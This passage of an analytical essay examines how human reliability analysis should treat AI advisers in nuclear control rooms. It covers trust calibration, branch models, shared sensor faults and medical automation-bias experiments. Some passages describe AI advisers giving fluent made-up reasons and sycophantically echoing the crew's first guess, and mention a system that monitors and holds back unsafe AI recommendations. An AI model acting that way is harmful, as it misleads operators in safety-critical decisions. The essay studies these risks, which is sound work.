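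The researchers varied five conditions: experience, boredom (5 or 30 minutes of watching), task complexity, available time, and whether the system warned the operator. Time, complexity and the warning had statistically significant effects on how quickly participants took over. With 60 seconds available, they always did so in time. With 20 seconds, they failed in these shares of trials:

| Task | With warning | Without warning |
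|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 0% | 25% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | 25% | 100% |

Removing the warning raised the failure rate by 25 percentage points when the task was easier, and making the task harder raised it by the same amount when the warning was present. If these effects simply added together, 50% of attempts would have failed with a harder task and no warning, but every attempt failed. There were few trials, so the exact size of the interaction is uncertain. Still, losing a warning plausibly does most harm to an operator who is already busy.

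This is only partial support for new factors. Experience, complexity and available time are already on the standard lists, and an analyst could put boredom under stress or fitness for duty. Of the five, only the warning describes the automation, and a defender of the existing factors would rate a missing warning under the interface. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues mention complacency and trust among the influences other researchers had proposed, but they didn't vary either.

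### Earlier lists for ship operators

*On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2018) reviewed what researchers expected to affect these operators. The four recurring influences were information overload, situation awareness, skill degradation and boredom. Overload was a concern partly because one operator might have to watch several ships, and one European project planned for six.

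Ramos and colleagues didn't recommend adding these four to a list as they stood, because some may be impossible to observe and their definitions may overlap. They showed where existing methods could already account for them. In SPAR-H, for example, overload could go under stress, and skill degradation under experience and training. They noted that HRA methods generally treat situation awareness as a result of other factors. If an operator fails to notice another ship because of fatigue or a poor display, the analyst rates the fatigue or the display.

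They did want a set of factors designed for ships, since most methods come from nuclear power and may not suit work in a shore control centre. But they were more cautious about situation awareness than the 2024 control-room paper, which Ramos and Mosleh also co-wrote. That paper suggests finding a way to add situation awareness to the lists. The earlier position seems better, because an analyst who rates both a poor display and the poor awareness it causes has counted one problem twice.

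### Four factors proposed for AI in control rooms

The Nuclear AI Wiki proposes factors specifically for AI. It is an online reference based on six reports by Michael Hildebrandt (2026), who works at the same Norwegian institute as Bye. Its page *Performance Shaping Factors* lists four:

- AI system reliability: the probability that the advice is correct for a given type of task.
- Operator trust calibration: how well the operator's trust matches the AI's actual reliability.
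- AI-operator communication quality: how clear and specific the output is.
- Recommendation specificity: whether the AI recommends a definite action or makes a general observation.

Specificity is included because wrong advice is more dangerous when it is specific. A crew can act at once on "isolate generator B", but if told to "check the steam generators", they must first find the leak themselves.

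However, specificity is also part of the definition of communication quality. An analyst could therefore rate the same definite recommendation as good communication and as a source of danger. The wiki's summary of *Report 5*, Hildebrandt's report on HRA, lists the correctness of the recommendation instead of its specificity. Correctness overlaps with reliability, which is how often the recommendations are correct.

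The summary also describes how existing methods might account for AI. SPAR-H could have extra multipliers for reliability and trust, but its dependence rules can't represent a response that depends on both an earlier action and the AI's recommendation. IDHEAS-ECA would be easier to extend because it separates failure modes from the conditions that contribute to them and already covers teamwork, which could include working with an AI.

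In that extension, automation bias (accepting automated advice without enough checking) is a way decision-making can fail. But the same summary calls it a performance-shaping factor when describing which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty, and by Groth's standards it can't be both.

The wiki presents the four factors as a proposal, not as findings. All its numbers are illustrative, and as of April 2026 it reported no known data from nuclear evaluations of AI that could replace them. Its result that AI reliability and automation bias dominate the uncertainty therefore depends on the values Hildebrandt assumed. That result is a reasonable guide to what simulator studies should measure first, but it can't show how much either one matters in a real control room.

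### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Bye notes that engineers often say they trust a system when they mean that it performs well. He would call this trustworthiness, a property of the system, and keep "trust" for the user's attitude. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, similarly separates the information a machine provides from the user's perception of it, and the user's attitudes from the behaviour that follows.

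Behaviour matters most for an error probability. If the adviser identifies the wrong generator, a crew that distrusts it but follows it because time is short will isolate that generator, just as a crew that believes it will. This is a reason to define trust calibration as how closely a user's reliance on an adviser matches how often the adviser is right in that situation.

A crew can follow an adviser exactly as often as the adviser is right and still make many errors. Suppose an adviser is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the crew follows it in 900. The crew may have followed all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, or it may have followed 90% of each, accepting 90 wrong recommendations and overriding 90 right ones. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so an analyst needs to know separately how often crews follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

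A more serious difficulty arises when the human failure event is that the crew follows wrong advice, because the share of wrong recommendations they follow is then the error probability itself. To be a factor, trust calibration has to describe something the analyst can know beforehand, such as how crews handled wrong advice in other simulator exercises.

Watching whether operators check the advice may not be enough. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes a simulator study by Taylor and colleagues in which operators used computerised procedures that sometimes failed. The operators always double-checked the steps but still missed some of the wrong indications. Wrong indications can be especially hard to spot when they match what the operator expects.

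### Separating explanation from layout, and opacity from complexity

Explanation quality is how well an adviser's reasons help the user tell right advice from wrong. Interface layout affects whether the crew can find and read those reasons, but it doesn't help once they have read them. For example, "the water level in generator B is rising" may be true and easy to read and understand, but it is a poor reason to isolate B if the level would also be rising without a leak there.

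*Explicating the trust process* makes a related distinction between explainability (what the machine outputs about its decision), interpretability (how the user processes that output) and understanding (the user's picture of the machine). None of these guarantees that the user will notice a mistake.

Interface opacity depends on what the crew can't see about the adviser, not on how complex the program is. A crew could know which sensors a complex program used, and whether it had been tested on a similar case, without understanding its internal calculations. A program with one simple rule can be opaque if the crew can't see the rule. Task complexity is separate, because some diagnoses are hard however much the adviser shows.

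An adviser that gives no reasons could get a bad rating for both explanation quality and opacity. One way to avoid this double counting is to rate missing reasons only under opacity, and keep the worst rating for explanation quality for reasons that do more harm than silence. Draft levels for the three factors might then look like this:

| Factor | Favourable | Nominal | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
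| Trust calibration | In exercises on this type of event, crews follow right advice and catch most wrong advice | Crews know where the adviser tends to fail but have had little practice with wrong advice | Crews accept or reject advice on this type of event whether or not it is right |
| Explanation quality | Reasons name readings that the crew can check and that would differ if the advice were wrong | No reasons, or reasons that make no difference to the crew's judgement | Reasons make wrong advice more convincing |
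| Interface opacity | Crew can see the readings used, and the adviser flags unfamiliar cases | Crew can see the readings used but not whether the case is unfamiliar | Crew can see only the recommendation |

### A crew that is right to trust the adviser, except in rare events

Suppose an AI adviser handles 1,000 disturbances. It is right 99% of the time in the 980 familiar ones and half the time in the 20 rare ones, so its overall accuracy is 98%. If the crew follows 98% of its advice in both familiar and rare disturbances, their reliance closely matches its accuracy on average. In the rare ones, though, they almost always follow advice that is wrong half the time. This matters because accident models consist largely of rare events.

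The draft levels avoid this mistake by rating each type of event separately, but the analyst then needs data on very rare events. SPAR-H's "insufficient information" rating would be a bad default for trust calibration, because information will usually be missing where the adviser has been tested least. An unfavourable rating would be safer until exercises justify a better one, although it would penalise every new adviser at first.

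Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that AI could give operators good and bad advice at random to keep them actively involved. In a simulator, this could also provide the record an analyst needs. The record would have to be recent, because Skogstad and colleagues expect operators to react more slowly and become less likely to take control as they come to trust a system more. A rating from the adviser's first month could be too favourable a few years later.

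### A fluent explanation of wrong advice

Suppose generator A is leaking, but the adviser recommends isolating B. It explains clearly and correctly that the water level in B is rising, but the level is rising because a valve is letting in too much feedwater. It doesn't mention the radiation alarm on A. An analyst who judged the explanation by its clarity would rate it highly, but under the draft levels it is unfavourable because it makes the wrong advice more convincing.

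To give that rating, the analyst has to see the explanations the adviser gives when it is wrong. A random sample of ordinary output will include few of them. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, only about one explanation in 100 will be for wrong advice. The adviser may also give helpful reasons when it is right and misleading ones when it is wrong, and a single rating can't describe both.

An adviser's reasons may not help the crew, even if the crew can check them, when the evidence behind them is wrong. *Needs for change of human reliability analysis for new advanced reactors* (Arigi and Bye, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX accidents to show how automation can work as designed and still cause a disaster when a faulty sensor gives it the wrong input. If an adviser and the crew's display depend on the same faulty sensor, comparing them will only confirm the mistake.

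### An opaque adviser that is almost always right

Suppose a crew without an adviser misdiagnoses a fault once in 100 attempts. The plant then installs an opaque adviser that is right 999 times in 1,000, and the crew always follows it, so they now misdiagnose the fault once in 1,000 attempts. An analyst who multiplied SPAR-H's nominal error probability of 0.01 by an invented factor of 5 for opacity would get 0.05. That is 50 times the true probability, and it would make the plant appear safer without the adviser.

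The multiplier applies to every diagnosis, but opacity does most of its harm when the adviser is wrong. Suppose crews fail to catch 20% of the wrong recommendations from a transparent adviser and 80% of those from an opaque one. If they always follow right advice, the probability of a misdiagnosis is 0.0002 with the transparent adviser and 0.0008 with the opaque one. Opacity makes a misdiagnosis four times as likely, but either adviser is much better than none. An opacity factor would therefore make more sense if analysts applied it only to the crew's response to wrong advice.

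### The adviser's reliability as a factor

The reliability factor in the Nuclear AI Wiki is odd because it describes the machine, while performance-shaping factors are supposed to explain how well people perform. Ramos and colleagues repeat Groth and Mosleh's rule that a factor should affect the person directly. For example, a broken pump affects the person directly, but the fatigue of the worker who returned it to service does not. The adviser's long-run accuracy is similarly indirect, because the crew has to respond to the recommendation on the screen.

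A supporter could point out that HEART already has a condition for unreliable instruments. But unreliable instruments generally make a task harder, whereas a more reliable adviser can give less wrong advice and also make crews more likely to accept the wrong advice it does give. Suppose one adviser is wrong 10% of the time and crews accept 30% of its wrong advice, so 3% of cases end in error. A better adviser is wrong 1% of the time, but crews have learned to depend on it and accept 80% of its wrong advice, so 0.8% of cases end in error. One multiplier for reliability can't represent both the drop in wrong advice and the rise in acceptance. Accident models already include failure probabilities for machines, and the adviser's own error rate seems to fit better there.

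### What analysts do not rate, designers do not fix

The best argument for separate factors is that they would help designers improve AI advisers. Boring also finds longer lists of factors useful for design. If an analyst using SPAR-H lets an adviser's excellent layout cancel out its failure to give reasons, the result won't show designers that reasons are missing. A separate opacity factor would record the problem and show how much it added to the calculated risk.

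In the ferry experiment, for example, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues varied the warning separately, so they could recommend that developers work on effective alarms. If they had compared only "good" and "poor" interfaces, they would have known less about what to recommend.

One objection is that guidance notes under the existing factors could do the same job. Following these notes, analysts could check under the interface factor whether the crew can see which readings the adviser used, and under training whether the crew have practised with wrong advice. This would avoid adding another multiplier that might overlap with the others. Arigi and Bye say that a method suits a new kind of reactor only if it can include the appropriate factors, but they think methods such as IDHEAS-ECA may be able to do this.

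This reply is convincing for opacity and explanation quality in IDHEAS-ECA, where developers could add an attribute with its own weight and designers could see its effect. It is less convincing in SPAR-H, where the single interface rating would still hide the answer.

Of the three, trust calibration has the strongest case for being a separate factor. An analyst can infer little from an operator's licence and years of experience about how they respond to wrong advice, and a general rating for training could easily miss this. Trust calibration is also the hardest of the three to separate from the error, so an analyst would need results from exercises that include wrong advice before rating it.

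## The view that AI advice belongs in the event model, not in a factor

A crew's acceptance of wrong advice is hard to rate as a condition because it is already a failure, or close to one. Some analysts would therefore model it as an event in the PRA. They would add one branch for whether the advice is right and another for whether the crew follows it, and estimate a probability for each.

### Branches for the advice and the response

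The Nuclear AI Wiki describes this approach on its page *PSA Integration*. Each decision that the AI influences splits into four paths, depending on whether the advice is right and whether it is followed. Following right advice and overriding wrong advice count as successes, and the other two paths count as potential errors.

Crews who override wrong advice can still fail, because they have to make the diagnosis themselves. If crews follow wrong advice in 45% of cases and misdiagnose the fault in 9% of the cases where they override the advice, they fail in about 50% of cases with wrong advice. An analyst needs this total, not just the share of wrong advice that crews follow.

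Another page of the wiki, *Human Reliability Analysis*, proposes three new human failure events: acting on a wrong recommendation, rejecting a right one, and failing to detect a hallucination (something the AI has made up). The third overlaps with the first. If a crew isolates the wrong generator because the adviser invented a radiation alarm, the PRA should count one failure, not two. An undetected hallucination needs its own event only if it does harm in another way, such as when the crew uses an invented reading in a later task.

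The two branches also need different evidence. Engineers can test how often the adviser is right by running it on simulated faults, much as they would test other equipment. To learn how people respond to the advice, they have to study real crews and give some of them wrong advice.

### Working the numbers

Suppose a crew without an adviser misdiagnoses a certain fault 5% of the time. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the crew errs in 2% of cases when the advice is right and 50% when it is wrong. All these figures are invented. The total is:

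0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.019 + 0.025 = 0.044

The adviser makes the crew slightly more reliable overall. But when it is wrong, the crew fails ten times as often as an unaided crew does on average, and these rare cases account for more than half of the remaining errors. In the next table, only the adviser's accuracy changes.

| Advice that is right | Errors with right advice | Errors with wrong advice | Total error | Multiplier that would give this total |
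|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 5.2 |

The adviser helps only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. The bottom row might represent a scenario in which a misleading instrument makes the advice wrong half the time. The adviser, the crew and the training are the same in every row, yet the multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 5.2. One fixed multiplier can't represent this, because the correct value, and even whether it is above or below 1, depends on the adviser's accuracy in the scenario.

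Analysts rate each scenario separately, so they could choose a different factor level for the one with the misleading instrument. With enough levels, a factor could reproduce the whole table. But the analyst would have to work through the branches to know which level to choose.

The multiplier of 5.2 is also calculated from an unaided error probability of 0.05, but the crew would probably do much worse than that with a misleading instrument. If they misdiagnosed the fault half the time on their own, even a total of 0.26 would be an improvement. That total is probably too low, though, because a crew with a misleading instrument will reject more of the right advice. If their error probability with right advice rose from 0.02 to 0.20, the total would be 0.35, which is still better than 0.50. The analyst therefore has to compare the crew with and without the adviser in the same scenario.

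### A branch model from 2008

The idea is older than current AI. Lee, Kim and Seong (2008), in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, modelled an operator who uses a computer program that lists possible faults and their causes. In their scenario, a steam generator tube ruptures and the pressurizer's pressure sensors fail, so the reactor doesn't shut down automatically. The operator has to recognise this and shut it down by hand.

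For the diagnosis, they use this formula:

P(correct) = P(operator right) × [P(aid right) + P(aid wrong) × q] + P(operator wrong) × P(aid right) × r

Here q is the chance that an operator who is right keeps to the diagnosis when the aid is wrong, and r is the chance that an operator who is wrong accepts the aid's correction. Lee and colleagues assumed that both were 50% for skilled operators and 30% for novices. They took most of the basic error probabilities from THERP. These are their results for the chance that the operator fails to shut down the reactor, using analogue indicators and no other aids:

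| Diagnosis aid | Skilled operator | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0174 | 0.0233 |
| 99.9% reliable | 0.0140 | 0.0181 |
| 99% reliable | 0.0166 | 0.0221 |
| 95% reliable | 0.0292 | 0.0381 |

In this model, an aid that is right 95% of the time makes skilled operators fail about 1.7 times as often as they do without it. The formula shows that when q and r are both 50%, the aid improves the diagnosis only if it is wrong less often than the operator. Novices catch fewer of the aid's mistakes and accept fewer of its corrections, so they need an aid that is better relative to their own ability. If q and r are both 30%, the aid must be wrong less than about 43% as often as the novice.

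Lee and colleagues describe the work as a feasibility study and call for experiments. They modelled one operator instead of a crew, and the results depend heavily on the assumed recovery rates. They also chose the aid's reliability instead of calculating it from the sensors. If the aid reads the failed pressure sensors, a reliability of 95% or more could be far too high for this scenario.

### Factors can set the probabilities on the branches

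The branch model still needs performance-shaping factors, because the analyst has to explain why crews err in 50% of cases with wrong advice rather than 10%. The likely reasons are the familiar ones of little time, poor training and advice the crew can't check. An analyst could therefore combine the two approaches, using branches to separate right advice from wrong and factors to adjust the crew's error probability on each branch.

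For example, suppose an opaque adviser makes wrong advice harder to catch, and an analyst represents this with a multiplier of 5. Multiplying the 0.50 error probability for wrong advice by 5 would give an impossible 2.5, but the corrected SPAR-H rule gives 0.83. If the advice is right 95% of the time, the total error probability rises from 0.044 to 0.061, so the adviser now does more harm than good. Applying the same multiplier to the whole task would have raised the total to 0.22, or 0.19 with the correction.

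A factor can also push the two branches in opposite directions, and a single rating for that factor would hide the trade-off. For example, training that makes crews more sceptical might halve their error probability when the advice is wrong, to 0.25, but double it when the advice is right, to 0.04. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the total error probability rises from 0.044 to about 0.051, but if it is right half the time, the total falls from 0.26 to 0.145.

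It also complicates the wiki's advice on missing data. *PSA Integration* recommends using pessimistic values for the AI's reliability and for automation bias, to see whether the adviser is still beneficial. A low value for reliability is pessimistic if crews do better with right advice. A strong tendency to follow the AI is pessimistic only when the advice is wrong, since it prevents errors when the advice is right. To be pessimistic in both cases, the analyst would have to assume that crews readily follow wrong advice and often reject right advice. Real crews may not behave like that, but an adviser that still reduces error under those assumptions is probably worth having.

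The main practical objection to branches is that they multiply quickly. Ten decisions with four paths each produce more than a million combinations. Some decisions also need more than two paths for the advice, because the wrong answers "no rupture" and "wrong generator" lead to different plant states. Analysts could calculate most of the totals outside the PRA and enter each as one error probability, as in the examples above. They would need separate branches only where the kind of mistake affects what happens next.

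### When the same fault misleads the crew and the adviser

People sometimes treat an AI adviser as a second check for hazards. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues on this basis against rejecting AI systems for laboratory safety just because they identify fewer than 70% of hazards. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, and they miss hazards independently, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

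The calculation assumes that the researcher's and the AI's misses are unrelated. Suppose instead that neither can detect 10% of hazards, perhaps because nobody entered a chemical in the inventory. If the researcher still finds 80% overall and the AI 70%, and their other misses are unrelated, together they would miss about 12% of hazards, twice as many as before. If the researcher stops looking and relies on the AI, the figure is 30%, which is worse than the 20% the researcher would miss working alone.

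Radpour recognises that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expects an AI adviser's errors to be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. That seems reasonable for fatigue, since software doesn't get tired, but it is much less reasonable for a control room where the crew and the adviser read the same sensors.

HRA's rules for dependence deal with links between human actions. *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual considerations, which are whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time or place, and whether their cues overlap. The rules don't cover a wrong recommendation from an AI adviser, because it is not a failed human action.

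An analyst could extend the dependence rules to the adviser by treating it as another member of the crew. *PSA Integration* objects that the relationship is somewhere between independence and complete dependence, but THERP and SPAR-H already have levels in between. The more serious problem is that a preset level doesn't distinguish a crew that believes the adviser from a crew misled by the same sensor as the adviser. Practice with wrong advice might help a crew that believes the adviser too readily, but it would do little for a crew whose instruments agree with the wrong advice. That crew needs a separate source of evidence.

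*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) offers a better starting point. Its method represents a shared condition, such as a procedure or an indication, as a cause of two failures. When one failure occurs, the analyst updates the probability that the condition is bad and recalculates the probability of the other failure. The method can also represent a failure that worsens conditions for the next task, for instance by using up time.

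They developed this reasoning for pairs of human failures, but it also applies to an adviser. For example, suppose a sensor is misleading in 1% of events. When it is misleading, the adviser and an unaided crew each have a 50% chance of getting the diagnosis wrong. Otherwise, the adviser is wrong 2% of the time and the crew 3%. On average, the crew is wrong in about 3.5% of events. But if the adviser is wrong, the chance that the sensor is misleading rises from 1% to about 20%, and the crew's chance of error rises to about 12%. That is before the crew has seen the advice, and any tendency to believe the adviser would raise it further.

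Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the shared-condition part of the method on a task in which operators open relief valves by hand after a loss of power. Applying this part to an AI adviser would require data on which inputs the adviser shares with the crew's displays and how often those inputs fail. Plant engineers can probably supply much of this data, which makes it easier to get than a measure of trust.

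### ATHEANA's search for situations that invite error

A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which the NRC developed in the 1990s, already puts most of the effort into finding dangerous situations. *Philosophy of ATHEANA*, by Bley, Kolaczkowski and colleagues, says that earlier methods in effect estimated how often operators make random errors under the expected conditions. Bley and colleagues would rather estimate how often a situation arises in which error is very likely. They call such a situation an error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and performance-shaping factors that leads people towards the wrong action.

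The accident at Three Mile Island fits this description. A relief valve stuck partly open, but the indications led the crew to believe that the reactor's coolant system was full, so they stopped the pumps that were adding water. This was an error of commission, and it made sense given what they believed. Bley and colleagues also cite a 1995 NRC report that found 14 events over 41 months in which staff inappropriately bypassed or disabled safety features.

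The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) tells analysts to begin with the accident as the PRA normally describes it and look for weaknesses in training, procedures and displays. They then go through the scenario again, looking for plausible variations that would expose those weaknesses, such as a key indicator that is out of service or a pump that fails gradually instead of all at once. Experts estimate the probability of error in each context, and the analyst combines the results:

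P(failure) = sum over all contexts of P(context) × P(unsafe action in that context)

This is the same arithmetic as the branch model, with "the advice is wrong" as one of the contexts. In the guide's example, the crew has to start "bleed and feed" cooling and keep it running. The accident develops as expected 90% of the time and in a more difficult way 10% of the time.

| Unsafe action | Expected context (90%) | Difficult context (10%) |
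|---|---|---|
| Failing to start the cooling | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Stopping it too early | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The total is about 0.02, and more than half of it comes from the difficult context, which occurs only one time in ten. The analyst can enter 0.02 in the PRA as a single event or add branches for the contexts and unsafe actions. The guide recommends separating unsafe actions when they have different causes or error rates, or when one of them affects a later human failure. These are also good reasons to keep wrong advice on its own branch.

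The wiki's page *ATHEANA* argues that AI advice can create an error-forcing context by making the wrong action look right. The adviser may give fluent but made-up reasons for its recommendation. It may also be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user already thinks. In that case, the crew's own first guess helps produce the wrong advice, and the simple branch model no longer works because it sets the adviser's accuracy before the crew does anything. The analyst would need to estimate that accuracy separately for crews whose first guess is right and crews whose first guess is wrong.

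The harder tube rupture described earlier, with its broken steam line and failed radiation indications, shows how the search might work. An analyst would give the adviser those inputs and see what it recommends. If it diagnoses only the broken steam line, the low steam pressure will seem to confirm the diagnosis, and the missing radiation alarms will seem to rule out a ruptured tube. Half the crews failed this scenario without any adviser, so it is an obvious case to test before installing one. An analyst who only rated the adviser's general quality might never think of it.

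The NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards criticized ATHEANA when it reviewed *NUREG-1624, Revision 1, Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines* (1999), the full description of the method. The committee approved of the shift from blaming operators to studying context, but thought the calculation of probabilities still needed significant development. It worried that the search took so much work that analysts wouldn't attempt it, and a trial on a fire scenario didn't convince it that the results were worth the effort. It also found the term "error-forcing context" misleading, because the document used it even for contexts that didn't make error more likely.

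The 2007 guide partly addresses this with a formal procedure for combining expert estimates. The guide requires the experts to have relevant experience or knowledge, which is a problem when they are estimating the effects of AI advisers that no crew has used in a real accident. For now, ATHEANA is probably more useful for finding situations where an adviser could mislead a crew than for calculating how often it would.

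### Simulating the crew over time

A more radical option, called dynamic HRA, is to simulate the crew and the plant together and count how often things go wrong. Analysts don't have to list every sequence of events in advance, because the sequences emerge as simulated operators act and the plant responds. This could capture effects that a branch model leaves out, such as a crew losing eight minutes to a wrong AI recommendation and then running out of time.

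The best-developed recent example is the Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER), from Idaho National Laboratory. *Rancor-HUNTER* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual operator that works through written procedures step by step while connected to a plant simulator. HUNTER repeats the scenario many times, drawing a new duration for each step in each run. A run can fail because the reactor gets too hot, the allowed time runs out, or the procedure ends without bringing the plant to the intended state.

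HUNTER still uses the eight performance-shaping factors from SPAR-H to adjust how long steps take and how often they fail. In the 2022 version that Park and colleagues describe, only stress, fitness for duty and available time could change automatically during a run. Stress builds for up to an hour and then fades over three hours, a pattern based on studies of stress hormones. If a new task begins before the stress from an earlier one has faded, HUNTER multiplies the two effects. The timing is therefore more realistic than in SPAR-H, but many of the multipliers are those that Boring and Blackman traced to THERP and expert judgement.

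Developers have demonstrated HUNTER on nuclear scenarios and compared its performance with people's. Boring, Ulrich and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Human in the Loop (VHITL)*, say it has reproduced human performance faithfully in various normal and abnormal scenarios. They are still researching whether it can do so in new scenarios and other fields, and they regard studies with real people as the gold standard. They would use HUNTER to run thousands of variations and pick out the ones worth testing with a crew. Ulrich and colleagues say they need more data to build virtual operators that work beyond the scenarios already modelled.

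They hope to get much of it from Rancor, a simplified simulator that students can learn in about 30 minutes. Rancor would produce far more data than full control-room simulators, which are expensive and scarce. It may also be suitable for studying how people respond to wrong advice in general. It is less suitable for estimating how experienced operators respond, because they have more knowledge to draw on when challenging an adviser.

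HUNTER's virtual operator follows procedures, so simulating an AI adviser would require a new rule for when the operator follows the adviser instead. If the developers set it to accept half of all wrong advice, the simulation could show what happens to the plant afterwards, but the 50% acceptance rate would still be an assumption.

Language models might seem to avoid this problem, because they can play the operators and make the decisions. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) had three AI agents act as the crew at Three Mile Island and, in separate runs, at Chernobyl. Each agent had a role and a rank, and received news about the plant in the order of the real events. Another AI agent then scored the conversation on measures such as how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how far they suppressed disagreement. Among runs with usable scores, 10 of 23 for Three Mile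 Island and 10 of 19 for Chernobyl met all the criteria for resembling the real accident.

These results are weak evidence that language models can predict human error. A hidden moderator watched for agents that behaved too sensibly and privately told them to return to their historical roles. In the Three Mile Island runs, it most often stepped in because agents were abandoning the wrong diagnosis sooner than the real crew had. The average delay of 134.8 minutes is close to the historical 138, but runs passed only if the delay was between 100 and 170 minutes. The accidents are also famous, so the model's training data probably included accounts of them.

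The interventions may be the most useful result for anyone studying AI advice, because without them the simulated operators recovered from a wrong idea too easily. A simulated crew with the same tendency would probably reject wrong advice more often than a real crew, which would make the adviser look safer than it is. Developers could check this by giving the same wrong advice to real crews and to simulated crews run without a moderator.

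In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) go further and estimate operators' error probability as they work. They combine ACT-R, an established computer model of memory and attention, with a language model that rates the factors from IDHEAS-ECA. If the predicted risk is too high, the system restricts what the AI can do and requires human approval. They report that, in a simulated digital control room, the system anticipated problems caused by the interface and held back unsafe recommendations. To trust the error probabilities, an analyst would also need to know that operators fail about as often as the system predicts.

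This design could also bring back the problem of shared causes. A neural network diagnoses the fault from 33 plant readings, and its diagnosis triggers the rest of the process, including the risk estimate. If a bad sensor causes a wrong diagnosis, the system could recommend the wrong procedure and also calculate the operator's chance of error for the wrong task. The estimated risk might then look low when the operator most needs a warning.

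## Evidence on trust, and whether existing factors capture it

Trust should have its own factor only if it adds information that the ratings for training, workload and interface quality don't provide. If two crews had the same rating on every existing factor, but one accepted 20% of wrong advice and the other accepted 80%, the existing list would be missing something important. If crews with the same ratings respond to wrong advice in much the same way, a trust factor would mostly repeat what the analyst already knows.

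To test this, researchers have to measure error on the same task without the adviser, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Without the unaided condition, they can't tell whether people failed because of the advice or because the case was hard. If they measure correct and wrong advice together, the benefit of one may cancel out the harm of the other. Researchers would also have to hold training, workload and interface quality fixed, and see whether reliance still differs.

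None of the experiments described here does all of this, and nearly all of them come from medicine. The evidence from process control is very thin. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) tested AI support with three press-line operators in car manufacturing. The operators handled four machine faults using two displays. One gave only warnings and error codes, and the other added causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. Apak recorded the accuracy of their decisions but reports no error rates, and the experiment had no unaided condition.

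### Doctors with right and wrong advice

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) come closest to the three-condition design in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 21 images of eardrums to 259 Swedish physicians and medical students and asked them to classify each as acute infection, fluid behind the eardrum or a normal ear. The participants then saw the same images in a new order, with invented probability scores presented as AI support. The scores favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

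Right advice cut the error rate from 33% to 17%. Wrong advice raised it from 59% to 75%, a ratio of about 1.3. The three images with wrong advice were clearly harder to begin with, which explains much of the gap between the two error rates with AI. The ratio of those two rates, 4.4, therefore overstates how much more likely error is with wrong advice than with right advice. Everyone took the unaided test first and no group repeated it without AI, so some of the change may come from seeing the images twice.

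A similar problem affects a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were given was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly and very experienced readers 46%. The review gives no unaided figures, so an analyst can't work out how much of the drop the advice caused.

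Dermatologists were much harder to sway. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 of them to rate 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI rating beside their own. The dermatologists knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its ratings were wrong. The published counts imply that wrong advice raised the error rate from 49% to 56%, a ratio of 1.14, while right advice lowered it only from 33% to 30%.

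Both experiments used still images and scripted advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain interview simulated patients by voice. Across 260 consultations, they randomized whether the doctor saw suggestions from an assistant built on the language model GPT-4o. The assistant also ran when its suggestions were hidden, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

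When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis often matched its mistake even with the suggestion hidden. This happened in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), compared with 29 of 51 (57%) when the suggestion was visible. The ratio is 1.4, but the difference isn't statistically significant (P = 0.09). About 21 of the 29 matching errors would probably have happened anyway, so attributing all of them to the assistant would overstate its effect. The doctors and the assistant were working from the same conversation about a difficult case, and analysts worry about a similar shared cause when a crew and an adviser read the same sensors. Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with it and 62% without. The authors' affiliations include the assistant's developer, Medsys AI.

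*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller and older study, but it includes a task that people rarely get wrong unaided. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays in each of four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the others, sham AI results were wrong for 12 images, labelling four cancers as normal and eight healthy chests as abnormal. In the condition with the largest effect, missed cancers on these 12 images rose from 2.7% without AI to 33%, and false alarms rose from 51% to 86%. The analysis covers only five readers, because the researchers excluded a sixth reader who had seen through the cover story.

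Bernstein and colleagues also describe a mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which used computer-aided detection, an earlier technology that marks suspicious areas. When the computer missed a cancer, 79% of readers who used it failed to report the cancer, compared with 54% of readers who worked without it.

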